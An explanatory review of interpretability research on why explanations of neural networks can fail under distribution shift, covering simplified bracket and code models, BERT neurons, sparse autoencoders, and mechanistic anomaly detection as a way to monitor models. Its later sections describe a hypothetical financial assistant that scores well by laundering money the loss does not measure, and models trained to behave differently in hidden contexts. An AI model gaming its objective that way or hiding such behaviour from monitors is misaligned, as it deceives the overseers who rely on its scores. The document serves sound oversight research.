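In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and standard deviation. They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming for a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100. Steering along a straight line produced the right mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to the target. A variant that used simple classifiers trained to read the mean from the activations worked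 well only between 300 and 500.

However, a wide spread is not always unnatural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own predictions became more spread out before narrowing again. The fitted curve contains only activations from lists with one constant distribution, so it leaves out states the model passes through when the distribution changes.

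Whether a steered state counts as natural therefore depends on which inputs the researchers used in the fit and how they connected the points. Weekdays or a list of means have an obvious order, but there is no agreed order for refusal or flattery. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered only the quantity that the model was about to output. They have not yet tried the method on the intermediate quantities that patching experiments usually try to find, such as the order of two names.

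## Simplified models that match on familiar data and fail on new data

An explanation restricted to familiar data can become inaccurate when the data change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified small language models in ways that researchers often use to interpret them, then checked whether each simplified version still made the same predictions as the original on new kinds of input.

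### Four dimensions were enough for short sequences

The main experiments used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences contain 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and every opening bracket has a matching closing one. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

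The model has two layers with one attention head each. An attention head passes information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each available position, then gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. The first layer appears to calculate the nesting depth at each position. The second then gives the most weight to the latest unmatched bracket at the right depth.

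Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. In the first, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the few directions that account for most of the vectors' squared length, and dropped the rest. In the second, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They mainly measured agreement by how often the original and simplified models predicted the same closing bracket, but they also compared how the two models distributed their attention.

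| Test set | What is new | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 symbols | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen structures, over 32 symbols | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than 10 | About 75% |

The simplified model used only four of the 32 dimensions, yet on seen structures it made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 percent of the time. On unseen structures it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

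In the two-thermometer example, SVD on readings from working thermometers keeps the direction (1, 1) and loses nothing. If the second thermometer breaks and the reading is (3, 0), projecting it onto that direction gives (1.5, 1.5). The simplified versions of models A, B and C then all return 1.5, while the originals return 3, 0 and 6. If the true temperature is 3, simplifying makes model A less accurate and models B and C more accurate.

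In the bracket model, the strongest directions encode whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and weaker ones help separate individual depths. The odd-even distinction may be enough for the simplest sequences, but it does not identify the right bracket. When the simplified model attended to the wrong bracket on unseen structures of up to 32 symbols, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the right one. With eight dimensions, the simplified model also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded.

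Friedman and colleagues tested a different simplification, which needs no data. The original model spreads its attention over several brackets, and they gave all the weight to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original often gave the right bracket the most weight, but the weight it gave to other brackets caused errors. Explaining that the model "attends to the matching bracket" would therefore have made the original seem more reliable than it was.

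The results on unseen structures are better evidence of the danger of testing on easy cases than of the danger of a change in the data. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from the training distribution, almost all of them had unseen structures, because there are 16,796 possible structures with ten pairs of brackets and billions with twenty. The results on these sequences were nearly identical to those on the long unseen structures, so the simplified model already failed on typical data. The test set on which it did well contained only short sequences, with at most 30 symbols.

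The experiments on computer code involve a clearer change in the data, from Java to other programming languages. Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified version agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75 percent for Java and to as little as 61 percent for the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, which requires finding an exact position in that text.

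Not every change in the data caused a gap. Agreement was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In a task that converts instructions such as "turn thrice" into a list of actions, using a familiar verb in new combinations caused no gap, but longer sequences caused a small, consistent one. These 2023 experiments used very small models and simplified single components. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

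### One direction, a different concept in each dataset

Researchers can also make this mistake without building a simplified model. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, a language model from 2018. A neuron often seemed to encode a single, simple concept within one dataset, but a different concept when the sentences came from another dataset. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises this finding by describing the concepts from different datasets as "entirely unrelated".

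The effect also occurred for directions that combine many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. By analogy, the most north-easterly towns in Spain are in Catalonia, so someone with only a list of Spanish towns might wrongly conclude that "north-east" means "Catalan". In France, the most north-easterly towns are in Alsace. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing such interpretations on several datasets.

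### Do sparse autoencoder features depend on the training text?

Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to find meaningful directions. They approximate an activation h as

$$\hat h = Wz+b,$$

where each column of W is the direction of one feature, z contains the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and b is a constant. The matrix W is called the dictionary. Since the autoencoder learns W from activations on a particular collection of text, its features could reflect that text as well as the model.

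Some variation comes from the random seed rather than the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In one comparison, autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30 percent of their features in common. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

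The amount of training text also affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Autoencoders trained on much less text often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its features would still change with more data. Random samples of text generally gave better reconstruction, while deliberately varied samples often gave features that were easier to describe automatically.

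*FaithfulSAE* (2025) attributes some unreliable features to training text that the language model handles poorly, and proposes training the autoencoder on text that the model generates. This removes the need for an outside dataset, but the generated text is still one particular set of inputs.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of what goes wrong on new text. A model's activations are concentrated in a limited number of directions, which they call the active subspace. When the text changes, this subspace rotates, but the dictionary stays where it was. They measure the mismatch as

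$$\Delta=\|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

where each Π projects activations onto a subspace, one for the new text and one for the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the second thermometer always reads 0, the active direction turns from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The mismatch is then 1, out of a maximum of √2 for single directions, and projecting onto the old direction loses half the squared length of every reading. Lim and colleagues proved that Δ limits this kind of loss from above and below.

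Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new active subspace and then refits it, keeping the feature strengths z unchanged. It uses about 2,000 activations from the new text and takes half a second for GPT-2. The table shows results for sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. The score measures how much the model's output falls when the 32 most important features are removed, so a higher score means the features matter more to the output.

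| New text | Original dictionary | Retrained on new text | Rotated and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later web pages | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| Prompts that encourage false answers | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement on the third kind of text was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794. The theory also doesn't fully explain the gains. For a transcoder, a related method that predicts a block's output from its input, rotation alone eliminated the mismatch on GPT-2 but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step, refitting, raised the score to 0.96 but brought back some of the mismatch.

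Refitting can also change what a feature means. For a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", the original transcoder's three selected features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities (score −0.55). After refitting, the same features at the same strengths favoured nationalities (score +1.39). The new result makes more sense, but feature labels based on the old text may no longer apply.

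Other evidence is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked well across several datasets, but the standard search method failed to find them. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers did better on unfamiliar images when they used autoencoder features instead of the original activations, except with one older type of network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to reconstruct familiar activations doesn't guarantee how its features will behave on other activations. Autoencoder features can work well on new data, but researchers need to test whether they do.

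A poor fit can also be a useful warning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses measurements from sparse autoencoders to detect small changes in prompts that can make a language model perform worse.

### Testing explanations under controlled shifts

In *Position* (June 2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis. If it describes a real mechanism, it should predict the model's behaviour beyond the examples that suggested it. They call for tests under controlled shifts, which change the data so that the supposed mechanism still works but any competing shortcut fails. The interpretation should predict when the model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change the result.

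For the bracket model, such a test could use longer sequences without deeper nesting. The proposed mechanism, matching brackets by depth, would still give the right answer, but a model that distinguished only odd from even would make mistakes. On the deeper sequences, however, the original model is wrong about a quarter of the time, so a good explanation has to predict its errors as well as its correct answers.

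It is hard to know whether a shift in the data preserves the model's mechanism. If an explanation fails on the new inputs, it may have been wrong from the start, or the model may have switched to another mechanism for them. An explanation can also pass one test and fail another. For example, putting all the attention on one bracket was a faithful simplification for new structures but not for new depths.

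Comparing the steps inside the model as well as its outputs makes a test stricter, but the result still depends on the inputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to a model "over some data distribution D" to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own for inputs from D. This rules out an explanation that reaches the right output by the wrong steps. But projecting the thermometer readings onto (1, 1) reproduces every reading exactly while both thermometers work, so it meets the definition on that data and still fails when one breaks.

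Ayonrinde and Jaburi let whoever wants the explanation choose D. They also hold that what needs explaining about a neural network is how it generalises to unseen data. An explanation can do that only if D includes the kind of data people will rely on the model to handle, and such data may not be available when the explanation is written.

### Flagging outputs that the explanation does not account for

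Nobody can test an explanation on every future input, so mechanistic anomaly detection has been proposed as a way to check inputs as they arrive. Researchers first explain why a model behaves well on trusted data. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output on each new input, and flag the input if it doesn't. This differs from flagging inputs that are rare in the trusted data, because the model may process an unusual input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking input in an abnormal way.

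*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work with a heuristic estimator. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm 𝔾 that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments Π, which need not amount to a proof. One of the paper's examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once the arguments cover all 20 digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

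For a neural network M, the quantity to estimate is the loss L, a measure of how bad its output is. Researchers would look for arguments about the network's structure that make the estimated average loss on the trusted data D low:

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[L(x,M(x))]\,\big|\,\Pi\big).$$

Such arguments explain why the network does well on D. For a new input x\* on which the measured loss is also low, they would then calculate

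$$\mathbb{G}\big(L(x^*,M(x^*))\,\big|\,\Pi\big).$$

If this estimate is low, the reasons for the network's success on the trusted data also explain its success here. If it is high, the network has achieved a low loss for some other reason, and the method flags the input. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that normally scores well by making good decisions. On one input, it scores well by laundering money in a way the loss doesn't measure. The explanation for the assistant's usual success doesn't account for this score.

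The method would need a very good explanation. If Π described only the four-dimensional version of the bracket model, it would predict errors on many long sequences that the real model gets right. The detector would then flag those sequences even though the model was using its usual mechanism. An explanation that is too permissive could account for the money laundering as well, so the detector might not flag it.

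No suitable estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that could not predict its own errors, and tried to define this property by requiring the errors to average out over a chosen distribution of problems. They proved that the most direct way of combining two arguments to meet this requirement is #P-hard even for a simple problem, which means no efficient method is known. They also consider the choice of distribution arbitrary and would prefer a definition that doesn't need one. Other open problems are how to find the arguments and how to handle arguments that someone has selected to push the estimate up or down.

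They now favour using a statistical model of the network's activations at each layer as the explanation. This model would need to be richer than a simple bell-shaped distribution. Measures of distance from natural activations often failed to detect the planted pathways in Liu and Chen's experiments, which is another reason for caution.

The experiments so far have tested simpler detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used internal activations to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases. The "quirky" models had been trained to answer differently in certain contexts, so the detectors had a known change in behaviour to find. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may already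 be useful where mistakes do little harm, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The detectors look for differences in activations without first explaining the model's success, so these results don't test heuristic estimators.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing mechanisms through the network's parameters instead. It uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters. If a new input shares little of this dependence with a trusted set, the model may be handling it abnormally. Because the trusted set defines what is normal, the method can raise a false alarm over a harmless mechanism that is missing from the set, and can miss a harmful one that is in it.
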